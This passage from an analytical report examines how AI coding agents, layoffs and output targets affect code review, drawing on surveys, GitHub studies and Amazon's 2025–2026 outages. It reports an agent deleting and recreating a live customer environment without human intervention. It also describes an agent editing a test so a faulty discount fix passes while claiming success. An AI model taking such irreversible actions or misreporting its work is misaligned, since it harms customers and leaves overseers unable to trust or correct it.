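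Critics blamed Block's layoffs on over-hiring. Dorsey conceded that the company hired too many people during the pandemic, partly by building separate organizations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024 and that the criticism ignored how much the business had grown since. Block was already cutting staff before it gave AI as the reason. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged. Less than three weeks earlier, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a smaller round of cuts.

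In March 2026, Ahuja answered the critics with figures for gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level as the company grew, then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026. But most of the 2026 increase follows from the layoffs. If gross profit grows by 18 percent, as Block then expected, and the workforce shrinks by 40 percent, profit per employee rises by a factor of 1.18 / 0.6 = 1.97, whatever the reason for the cut. Block's own agent, goose, probably contributed little to the rise to $750,000, because the company only began using it internally around September 2024. The 2025 increase is better evidence for her view, although earlier job cuts could have contributed to it.

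The reason for a cut affects what happens to review. If a company had more engineers than it needed, output falls little when some leave, and the rest can review nearly as carefully as before. If agents do the work of the people who left, the team has as much code to review but fewer people to review it, as in the team of seven. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI. In March, SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) gave the cost of AI infrastructure as one reason for Meta's planned layoffs, and Amazon's finance chief also linked cuts there to AI spending. The remaining engineers then have to cover their former colleagues' work whether or not the tools are good enough yet, and reviewing less is one of the easiest ways to find the time.

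### Who takes on the extra work

Research on open-source projects suggests that experienced developers take on much of the additional checking. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft-owned projects before and after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It compared contributors who worked in the five programming languages the preview officially supported, including Python and JavaScript, with contributors who used others, such as Java and C++.

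Core contributors, the most active quarter, reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests after the release and made 19 percent fewer commits (saved sets of code changes). The least active quarter made 43.5 percent more commits. Pull requests also needed slightly more rework before the projects accepted them. The researchers conclude that AI moves work from writing code to checking it, and that a small group of experts does the checking.

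The effect on review is small, however. A typical core contributor would do about ten more reviews a year, and in the main comparison with other contributors this increase is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Ten reviews also seem too few to explain why the same person would make 164 fewer commits a year. The study could not observe who used Copilot. At the time, Copilot suggested lines of code and did not carry out whole tasks. Agents produce far more code per developer, so the burden on experts may now be much larger.

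A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper found nearly the opposite. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that open-source developers in that study shifted their time from project management, which includes reviewing other people's code, to writing code themselves. Both findings could be right, since developers who get an AI tool may prefer to write more code, which gives their colleagues more to check. After a layoff, the same person often has more of their own code to write and more of other people's to read.

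Some of the extra work moves into evenings and breaks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company that did not require employees to use AI. Scientific American reports that employees who adopted it took on more tasks, worked faster and worked longer hours, and some wrote prompts during lunch and meetings. Engineers also helped colleagues who had generated code with AI but not finished it. The researchers warned that the early gains could give way to fatigue and lower-quality work.

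Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells tools for tracking software teams, found a similar pattern among more than 500 developers. With AI, the developers merged 27.2 percent more pull requests and made 19.6 percent more commits outside their usual hours. The company's report does not establish that AI caused either change, but its chief executive, Lauren Peate, says that interviews pointed to pressure from employers to get more done. The figures suggest that developers spent extra hours writing code, but commits do not record review time, so the figures do not show whether developers also spent more time reviewing it.

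These studies are about the arrival of AI tools, not layoffs. But they suggest that working longer hours is less likely to let a smaller team keep up with review, because many developers have already used some of their free time to produce more code.

### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

The best economic evidence suggests that AI coding tools initially reduced hiring without increasing departures. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub's paid service for businesses. Companies that bought GitHub Copilot were already adding software engineers faster, so comparing them directly with companies that did not buy it would be misleading. The researchers instead used the dates when each company's GitHub contract came up for review, which the companies had set before Copilot went on sale to businesses.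 A review gave GitHub's sales staff a chance to offer Copilot, so companies with earlier dates tended to adopt it earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

Within a year, a contract review raised the share of companies with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points and lowered technical hiring by 0.087 on a logarithmic scale. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot adoption, technical hiring fell by about 36 percent at companies that adopted Copilot because of a review (−0.087 / 0.193 = −0.45 on the log scale), with a plausible range of 3 to 65 percent. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45 percent, with an even wider margin of error. The study found no detectable change in departures, or in total technical staff after a year.

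The number of programming jobs in the US is still growing. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) estimate that employment in programming-heavy occupations has grown about 3 percent a year more slowly since the release of ChatGPT than before. They adjust for how the industries that employ programmers have performed, but they can't rule out other causes specific to programmers.

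Neither study contradicts the companies that blamed AI for layoffs in 2026. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, and their results mostly reflect 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents that could complete whole tasks. But they suggest that layoffs are only part of the pressure on review. A hiring limit such as Shopify's can gradually shrink a team because nobody replaces the people who leave. A company that hires fewer junior engineers has less beginners' code to check for a year or two, but later it has fewer experienced engineers who know its products well enough to review changes.

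### What would show the effect of a layoff on review

No study appears to have isolated the effect of layoffs on code review. Block and Meta changed their tools, teams and output at about the same time as they cut staff, so company-wide figures can't separate the effects of these changes.

Meta's own records could probably do so. In the same few weeks of 2026, some of its teams lost over a third of their people while others lost far fewer, and all of them worked under the same overall AI policy. An analyst could compare how review changed in the two groups, using the design He and colleagues applied to output. The comparison would need weekly staff lists for each team and, for every pull request, the names of the author and reviewer, the waiting time, any written comments and, ideally, how long the reviewer had the changed files open. Logs of whether authors opened those files before submitting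 would cover the author check as well.

Comparing teams that lost staff with teams that did not would be fair only if their review trends were similar before the cuts. Managers may have taken people from teams whose workload was already falling, which would make the cuts look less harmful than they were. The analyst would also need to compare teams whose output grew at similar rates, to separate the effect of losing reviewers from the effect of having more code to review. Tracing later faults to the changes that caused them would show whether the lost review time had been preventing faults.

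## How developers check code when they are pressed for time

A reviewer who has ten minutes for a change that needs thirty can save time in several ways, some much riskier than others. In the online shop, the agent changed the pricing function and one line of a test. A reviewer who skims both files may well notice that the test now expects an expired code to give a discount. One who sees that all the tests pass, and so reads only the pricing function, has to work out from the code alone that it never refuses an expired code. One who reads only the agent's description sees just its claim that the bug is fixed. A reviewer can also approve the change without opening it or leaving a comment.

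Developers can save even more time by submitting the agent's code without reading it, which leaves the reviewer to read it and find the faults.

### Reviewers at one large software company

The most detailed evidence on these habits comes from Newman and colleagues. They interviewed 24 developers at one company for 50 minutes each and used the themes to write a survey, which ran from July 29 to August 21, 2026. They sent it to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and 2,590 gave usable answers. Questions about how review had changed went only to those who had worked as developers before AI-written code arrived. Most of these respondents saw only a random selection of the questions, so each comparison in the table uses 242 to 317 answers.

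| What reviewers experienced | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
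| I found problems the author should have caught | 31% | 35% | 28% |
| A change I wanted to review merged without me | 15% | 19% | 14% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author's revisions did not address my comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

The remaining respondents saw no change. The increases in the first five rows and the decreases in the last two are statistically significant, while the three rows in between show no clear trend. Hurried review is common at this company, but 59 percent of reviewers feel rushed only sometimes or never.

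A quick look is also less likely to catch faults when changes are larger and the faults are subtler. One interviewee described an AI tool's fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had reached the shared code.

Interviewees gave several reasons for feeling pressure to review faster. Some wanted to clear a long queue or unblock a waiting colleague, and others felt pushed by the code's author. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one said. Another complained that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes, while the time to review the result is "not factored into anything". The study's most direct link between a throughput metric and hurried review is a remark that merging three pull requests a week may count for more in performance reviews. The published survey results don't cover merge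 targets, so they don't show how many of the rushed reviewers had one.

Some results favor AI. Almost half of the respondents now see descriptions that lack context less often, and they see no clear change in how well authors test their work. The interviewees were more critical. They said that AI-written descriptions often leave out why the author made a change, and that AI-written tests sometimes check nothing useful. One said that more pull requests now have a description and tests at all, which could explain both views. This improvement carries a risk for hurried reviewers, because a clear description and a passing test can both be misleading, as they are in the shop's pull request.

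Developers may also read less on purpose. Of those surveyed, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 57 percent said they choose which parts of a pull request to focus on. A reviewer who leaves spelling and formatting to an automatic tool has more time to consider whether the change solves the right problem. But such choices probably don't explain the result on thoroughness, because there developers reported whether their reviews fell short of what they wanted.

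The survey's main weakness is its 9 percent response rate, since people with complaints about review may have been more eager to reply. If reviewers who now fall short of their own standards more often were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 31 percent of all the developers who received the survey, rather than 47 percent. That would still exceed the 25 percent who now fall short less often. The result on authors who can't explain their changes is less robust, because the same correction changes it from 49 against 26 percent to 32 against 34.

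Respondents also had to remember what review was like before AI, and the study did not measure any actual reviews. Three of its four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research as an intern there. The paper doesn't name the company it studied, but it refers to the ethics review at "our company". Seventy-eight percent of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent thought it had made it worse. Because Microsoft sells AI coding tools, this finding deserves more caution than the complaints do.

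### Authors who leave the reading to others

Several interviewees described reviewing code that its author did not understand. One had tried to coach a colleague's agent through review comments, while the colleague only passed messages between them. This reviewer said the result was more responsibility for reviewers and "zero responsibility on the authors". Another said people push out whatever the agent produced and expect others to be "the checks and balances".

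The forum posts that Baltes and colleagues collected in September 2025 contain similar stories. One reviewer asked the developers who submitted a pull request whether they knew what their code did, and refused to approve it when they did not. In another case, an AI-written change made the program stop processing a request early, which skipped most of the permission checks. A reviewer caught the fault, but someone skimming the code could easily miss one like it, because the danger is in what the program no longer does.

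These posts show what can happen but not how often, because they come from discussions of "AI slop" and the researchers left out one thread about using AI successfully.

In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey describe the same shift of work at Google, based on 1,110 written answers from its software engineers in the third quarter of 2025. An engineer can now generate a huge change quickly, but the reviewer still has to check every line. For all ten kinds of use the analysis covers, from writing code to learning, engineers complained about the time it takes to verify AI output. One felt "somewhat more productive" but spent more time "babysitting the AI". The article doesn't give the share of engineers who complained about review, and earlier survey questions may have steered people toward discussing code generation.

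Among the 415 developers surveyed for *The Fast and Spurious*, 25 percent of frequent AI users reported doing more code reviews, compared with 10 percent of infrequent users. Of the frequent users, 84 percent said AI had not reduced the time they spend reviewing, though this includes people whose review time stayed the same. One participant accused coworkers of "accidentally but carelessly" sabotaging the team, because AI saved them time but took up more of everyone else's.

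When developers submit code they haven't read, other submissions also become harder to review. Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's work more lightly than a beginner's. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues no longer does, because a good track record is little assurance when nobody knows how much of the code the colleague read. For this developer, every pull request now needs the same scrutiny, "as if an intern has written the code". Careful authors therefore lose some of the benefit of being careful, at least until reviewers can tell who checked their work.

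The survey respondents were less critical of authors than the interviewees were. Thirty-one percent said authors had become more respectful of their time, while 22 percent said less respectful, and repeated mistakes had become rarer. The researchers suggest this is because they chose most interviewees for their heavy review loads but sent the survey to a random sample. Code that authors submit without reading may therefore be a problem mainly for the busiest reviewers, who have the least time to deal with it.

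### Relying on tests, summaries and AI reviewers

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe what reviewers do with AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in VentureBeat, a technology news site, that 82 percent of respondents say developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58 percent say they understand the code's intent without understanding every detail, and 11 percent say they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26 percent are very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

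In another survey, LeadDev found that 57 percent of organizations require manual review of all AI-written code. The shop's pull request would still pass review under such a rule if the reviewer were among the 11 percent, because the code runs and the test passes.

It is harder to judge whether understanding the intent but not every detail is enough. It is enough for a change to the color of a button, but not for the expired discount code, where the intent is obvious from the title and the fault is in a detail. Reviewers would need to know which changes deserve a closer look, and 68 percent of respondents say that reviewers don't consistently know this.

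Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that nobody can read so much code line by line, "so people skim". His company benefits if businesses believe that people can't keep up with review. The survey supports part of his claim, since 45 percent of respondents call review capacity their biggest bottleneck. But it includes no observations of people skimming, and the 82 percent figure suggests that most organizations still try to review by hand.

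Reviewers can lean on AI reviewers the same way they lean on tests. When Newman and colleagues surveyed developers about using AI for review, 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it, and 54 percent found at least half the time that its comments had missed something important. Most developers (89 percent) said they check whether an AI reviewer's comment is valid, but that doesn't reveal faults the AI reviewer missed. If an AI reviewer leaves ten comments on the shop's pricing function and none on the test, a reviewer who works through all ten may feel thorough and still approve the wrong price.

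Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because people with long review queues are more likely to use it.

### A theory of how volume makes review shallow

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain how these habits develop. They gathered 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, randomly sampled 3,100 that discussed code review, and used language models to label the claims in them. They then used these labels to build a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links, each a claim that more of one factor leads to more or less of another.

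Agents lower code quality mainly by producing more code to review. Unless the team sets aside more time, each reviewer has to get through more changes in the same hours. Reviewers most often respond by reducing review depth, the attention they give to each change, which is faster but finds fewer faults. One writer gives the example of an engineer who is "skimming, not reading" when reviewing 200 AI-written pull requests in a work cycle.

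A heavy review load can also make reviews less thorough by wearing down reviewers' motivation. Teams can give people more hours for review, but this may tire them too, because many developers enjoy writing code more than reviewing it. One developer wrote that reading AI-written code for a few hours was more draining than writing code for twice as long.

In the theory, trust is a separate factor from time pressure. AI-written code often looks clean and professional even when it is wrong, which can make reviewers less careful however much time they have. Skepticism makes them more careful. One developer treats the code as the work of an overconfident junior colleague and reads every line "like it's a puzzle", which takes longer but catches more.

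In the theory, skimming also reinforces itself. Reviewers learn to spot subtle faults and understand how the product works by reading carefully. If they skim for a year, they become worse at careful review and may not be able to go back to it when the queue gets shorter.

This is a theory about what practitioners believe, and the researchers state that they "confirm none of these relationships". People with strong opinions write more posts than people without them, some of the articles come from companies that sell review tools, and AI may have written part of the material. The causes in the theory are properties of AI-written code, such as its volume and polish, and don't include merge targets. A target could still contribute to the same process by increasing the number of changes.

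When approval times fall, reviewers may have become more skilled, they may be reading less, or the team may be letting an AI system handle the easy changes. These explanations look the same in the approval records, so a company would need separate data on the depth of review, such as how long reviewers had each file open, to tell them apart.

### Opposite trends in open source

The same researchers also found evidence against a steady decline in review. They examined 2,860 public GitHub projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to roughly 12 percent in February 2026, just below the 14 percent or so for human-written ones. Among projects with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent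 in February 2026. The median time to merge an agent-written pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

These figures count a pull request as reviewed even if its own author was the only person to comment on it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from authors' own checks becoming visible, and the researchers found that review by a second person grew only modestly. In projects that merge some work unreviewed, 69 percent of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 percent of bug fixes. Developers probably see test changes as low risk because customers never run the tests. The shop's example shows why that can be a mistake, although a developer would have labeled that pull request a bug fix.

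*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share that requested changes fell by half. Between the first and last tenth of a person's reviews, the average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

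The researchers think reviewers probably got used to agents' code and checked it less closely, while agents' pull requests sat longer in the queue. They note that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as carefully.

That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but they only partly reflect it. Reviewers usually have to explain what is wrong when they ask for changes, but they can approve code without writing anything. If agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers read as carefully as before. All four of the main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and the study does not measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better code would make the rise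 in approvals rational.

They also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In a model fitted to each reviewer, approval rose with the number of agent-written pull requests the person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the date. This would be evidence against better agents as the explanation, because updates reach everyone on the same day. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects reliably. Experience can also improve the code, because someone who both assigns tasks to an agent and reviews the results will learn which tasks it does well.

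In January 2025, reviewers in the study's projects approved agent-written pull requests less often than human-written ones (31 versus 38 percent). By June, approvals had risen for agent-written code and fallen for human-written code, leaving the agents' approval rate about ten percentage points higher. If reviewers had simply been tired or overloaded, they should have become more lenient with human-written code too. The difference suggests a cause specific to agents, which could be growing trust, better code or both.

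The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They overlap by only about three months. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what regular reviewers did when they reviewed one, so more agent-written changes could get a reviewer even as each reviewer writes less. Neither pattern necessarily holds inside companies. At the software company that doubled its merged changes, both the share of changes with a human review and the share with a written comment fell.

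### Incentives, volume, trust and fatigue

The volume of code to review is the best-supported explanation for skimming and silent approval. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 56 percent found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22 percent found it easier. Every interviewee mentioned the problem, which can arise even when developers have no merge target.

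Incentives explain why developers submit code they haven't read better than review backlogs do, since developers can always read their own pull requests before sending them, however many other changes are waiting. Even at a company with no target or mandate, it is tempting to leave the check to the reviewer, and a merge target strengthens the temptation. Baltes and colleagues found that the most common topic in the forum posts they labeled, appearing in 26 percent of them, was the forces behind low-quality AI output, such as incentives and cost-cutting. One developer blamed a "huge push" to adopt an AI coding tool. These are the opinions of people who dislike the results, but they match what we would predict by simply weighing the effort of checking against its benefits.

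Developers seem to rely on passing tests and confident summaries more out of trust than because they are short of time. Yu and colleagues found a rise in approvals that was specific to agents and occurred in public projects, where company targets are probably less common. If trust is the cause, giving reviewers more time would help less than expected, because they would see no reason to use it.

Fatigue is the hardest factor to separate from the others, because a long review queue causes both fatigue and haste, so a tired reviewer is usually also overloaded. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56 percent said review drained them more than before and 24 percent disagreed, while 53 percent had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said that "a switch flipped" and the patience to read line by line was gone. In *The Fast and Spurious*, 65 percent of frequent AI users and 63 percent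 of infrequent users reported exhaustion. This suggests that using AI does not by itself wear people out, although an infrequent user may still spend all day reviewing the output of colleagues' agents.

None of these studies assigned deadlines or rewards at random, so they can't show how much each cause contributes. An experiment could measure this by giving reviewers the same set of changes, including one with a planted fault like the shop's edited test. Researchers would randomly vary how much time reviewers had, whether they earned a bonus for each approval, and whether they saw the agent's success report. If half of the unhurried reviewers found the fault, a comparison with about 170 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 35 percent among hurried reviewers.

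Even a precise result from such an experiment would understate the effect of a merge target at a real company, because the bonus would affect only how people review the changes they are given. A target also affects how many changes their colleagues submit and how carefully those colleagues check them first. A reviewer with no target can still end up skimming because the rest of the team has one.

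## Amazon's AI targets, job cuts and outages

Journalists have reported that Amazon pushed employees to use AI, raised output goals and cut many jobs, all within about a year. They have also reported outages that some employees blame on AI tools. Amazon disputes much of this account. Most of the internal documents are known only from journalists' descriptions, and there seem to be no public figures on how thoroughly Amazon's engineers review code.

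### From higher output goals to the Kiro memo

In May 2025, Amazon engineers told The New York Times that the company had raised their output goals while pressing them to use AI. A month later, chief executive Andy Jassy predicted in an email to all staff that AI would shrink the corporate workforce. He urged them to work out "how to get more done with scrappier teams" (Bansal, 2026, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, The Guardian).

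Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs that October. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that a memo announcing the layoffs mentioned the need to adapt to "transformative technology", but Jassy told investors that they were about "culture". Most of those who left were middle managers, so Amazon may have lost fewer code reviewers than the number of layoffs suggests. The large outage that month at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, was unrelated to AI coding tools. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* attributes it to an error in the system that translates internet names into addresses.

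In a November memo, Amazon steered its engineers toward Kiro, the coding tool it had released in July. The company would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). People Matters reports that Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's online store, signed the memo. Treadwell later led the review of the store's outages.

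Amazon also wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. That goal alone puts little pressure on anyone to merge unread code, because a developer could meet it by asking Kiro for one small function a week and reading the result carefully. Fierce Network reported that more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter objecting to, among other things, a "warp-speed approach to AI development".

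### The December outage

According to a February 2026 Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, AWS engineers let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people because AWS never published its internal report on the incident, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

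Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption was limited to one of 39 geographic regions and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS. No customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. In the statement, it did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, but argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool, or by hand.

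The Stack quotes Amazon as saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than expected. Correct permissions would have prevented the agent from deleting the environment, so the access fault was one cause. But it doesn't explain why the agent chose such a drastic repair or why nobody stopped it. A senior employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

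After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. This suggests that an engineer, or an agent using an engineer's account, could previously make at least some changes to them without a second person's approval. A colleague asked to approve the deletion of a live environment would very likely have questioned it. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

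Ordinary code review might not have helped, because Kiro apparently acted directly on a running system instead of opening a pull request. The engineers would have had to read its plan before letting it continue.

The Financial Times reported at least two AWS outages involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". PC Gamer describes the second event as apparently invisible to AWS customers, so the dispute may be over what counts as an AWS outage, not whether anything went wrong.

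### Dashboards, release goals and the January cuts

Amazon cut another 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026. Together, the two rounds removed nearly a tenth of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees in four months. Neither Roytburg nor Bansal says how many of those cut were software engineers.

By then, managers had dashboards that showed which AI tools their team members used and how often. Bansal reports that some managers aimed to have at least 80 percent of their team use AI every week, and one engineer said a senior colleague checked the figures daily. Another employee said the form for proposing a promotion now included a question about how the candidate had used AI.

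Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told The Guardian, "We don't mandate teams use AI tools." She said the company wanted to know which tools its teams used and whether they worked well, and did not instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. Managers can still consider it, and the question on the promotion form gives them a reason to.

The goals for releasing software probably matter more for review. Amazon expected most teams to release software three times as fast in 2026, and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold, according to an internal document described by People Matters. Amazon's senior leadership group tracked their progress. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) adds that the retail division counted weekly deployments per engineer, which measures how often new code goes live. About 60 percent of the division's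 teams had adopted what Amazon calls AI-native practices by February, against a goal of 80 percent.

If a team tripled the number of code changes it made after losing a tenth of its engineers, and everyone left spent as long on review as before, a change that used to get 30 minutes of review would get nine. However, a team can triple its releases by shipping the same amount of code in smaller pieces, which would give reviewers no more to read.

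The engineers who spoke to Bansal described pressure to work faster, but in their accounts people still checked the code. One developer said managers presented speed as "the number one priority", but she spent much of her time correcting or reverting Kiro's code. Amazon laid her off days after the interview. Another engineer, called Denny in the article, heard a teammate announce that an agent had saved about a week of work on a feature. Denny opened the code review and found dozens of comments from colleagues about basic problems. The teammate seems to have left the checking to these reviewers.

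In Amazon's training, instructors advised employees to review each step carefully before letting an agent start building. But a user experience researcher attended several sessions where the instructor said attendees could "just ask the AI to check its own work."

Bansal interviewed more than half a dozen current and former employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers. They may well be unhappier than most employees. MacLachlan said the vast majority of teams report getting a lot of value from the tools.

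### The March outages and the briefing note

On March 5, 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website lost access to checkout, prices and their account details. Roytburg reports that the outage lasted six hours and, citing the Financial Times, that it was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon said at the time that "a software code deployment" had caused the outage.

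Treadwell told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently" and that a weekly operations meeting on March 10 would examine why. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for the meeting. According to Rogelberg, the note described a "trend of incidents" over the previous months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many other systems. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several contributing factors.

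Roytburg reports that an earlier version of the document linked "GenAI-assisted changes" to incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. She credits this to the Financial Times, which she says viewed both versions, while The HR Digest credits CNBC. The deletion is hard to interpret without knowing who made it and why. Staff may have found that AI had played little part in the incidents, or they may have wanted to avoid an embarrassing leak.

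Treadwell also wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, CNBC reported. This is stronger evidence than the deleted item because Treadwell had signed the memo promoting Kiro four months earlier and so had little reason to exaggerate the risks of such tools.

Amazon responded publicly that the outages were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the outage that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

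Amazon's explanation of that incident is plausible, but it doesn't quite support the company's conclusion that the cause was "unrelated to AI". The engineer could have made the same mistake after reading the old wiki page directly, but might also have noticed its date or recognized a system that no longer exists. An AI tool's summary can leave out such clues. Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting one team's error spread further than it should have. As in December, a missing technical limit and an unchecked AI tool may both have contributed.

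The reply also covers AI's involvement in only a few outages over one week, whereas the note described a trend over several months. A "Gen-AI assisted change" might not contain any AI-written code, since the phrase could also describe an engineer entering a command that an AI tool suggested. Both documents could therefore be accurate. In its statement, Amazon did not specify how many of the earlier incidents involved AI.

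### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. According to Rogelberg, Treadwell described this in an email as one of the safeguards the meeting would introduce. Amazon told her that no such requirement existed, and said in its public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

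Amazon did tighten review in another way, through a 90-day "code safety reset" described in internal documents that Business Insider obtained. The reset covered about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV reports that engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the aim as adding "controlled friction" to changes while Amazon built longer-term safeguards.

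The reset may explain part of the dispute. The two-review rule, as NDTV describes it, depends on the system an engineer is changing, not on their seniority or use of AI. So Amazon could truthfully deny adding a rule for engineers who use AI while requiring more review of many of their changes. It is also possible that Treadwell proposed the sign-off rule but Amazon never adopted it.

For engineers on these systems, the reset conflicted with the goal of tripling releases. A second review takes time from someone who may also have a release goal, and Amazon had just cut staff.

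### After March

Amazon gradually moved away from counting how much AI its engineers used, but it kept counting what they shipped. By May it had given employees access to the rival tools Codex and Claude after they repeatedly asked, according to Tangermann in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. It also closed KiroRank, the leaderboard that some employees had cheated on. *When the Agent Games Your Metric* (2026) reports that its replacement, "normalized deployments", is meant to capture whether AI-generated code is useful and ships. This measure is harder to inflate than a token count, but it could still give credit for a faulty change that nobody has caught.

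On October 27, Amazon published a memo from its senior engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). It acknowledges that Amazon has in some cases used token counts, adoption of AI tools, and numbers of code changes and reviews in place of long-term results. The memo calls these metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. It does not list less careful review among the dangers. Counting reviews would give reviewers some credit for their work, but they would get the same credit for approving a change without comment as for spending an hour reading it.

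The memo also defends the metrics on the grounds that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Any such correlation could also arise because productive engineers adopt AI tools first, as they did at Uber. Terkowitz and his colleagues trust engineers' "strong ownership" to prevent any harm from targets. They still urge anyone who isn't using AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible.

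Bishop (2026) reported in November, in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, that the new role guidelines for engineers emphasize results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. Amazon is still interested in speed, though, and the same article describes an AWS team, Velocity Labs, that took an open-source AI model from idea to public release in less than a week.

### From pressure to outage, link by link

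The usual reading of these events is that pressure to use AI led engineers to check less, which let through a faulty change that caused an outage.

Documents show that Amazon employees were under pressure to use AI and meet output targets. Journalists have seen the Kiro memo, the dashboards and the release goals, and Amazon's October memo confirms that some managers measured token use and code changes. Amazon denies that it required anyone to use AI, but the reported 80 percent goal would count as an AI-use mandate.

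The evidence that this pressure reduced checking is much weaker. It rests on employees' accounts, which are mixed: Denny's colleagues had clearly read the agent's code. No published figures show how review coverage or written comments changed at Amazon, though such figures exist for the company that doubled its merged changes. In the December case, the senior employee said the engineers did not intervene, but did not say they were in a hurry or had a goal to meet. They may have trusted Kiro, or there may have been no rule requiring them to check. Treadwell's remark about unfinished safeguards fits the last explanation. If that explanation is right, Amazon would need better rules whether or not it changed its targets.

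There is better evidence that a check was missing when something went wrong. After an agent deleted a live environment in December, Amazon introduced the peer review that could have prevented the deletion. Amazon says that in the March incident involving AI, an engineer acted on wrong advice. The public doesn't know who wrote the changes involved in the other March outages, who reviewed them or how carefully.

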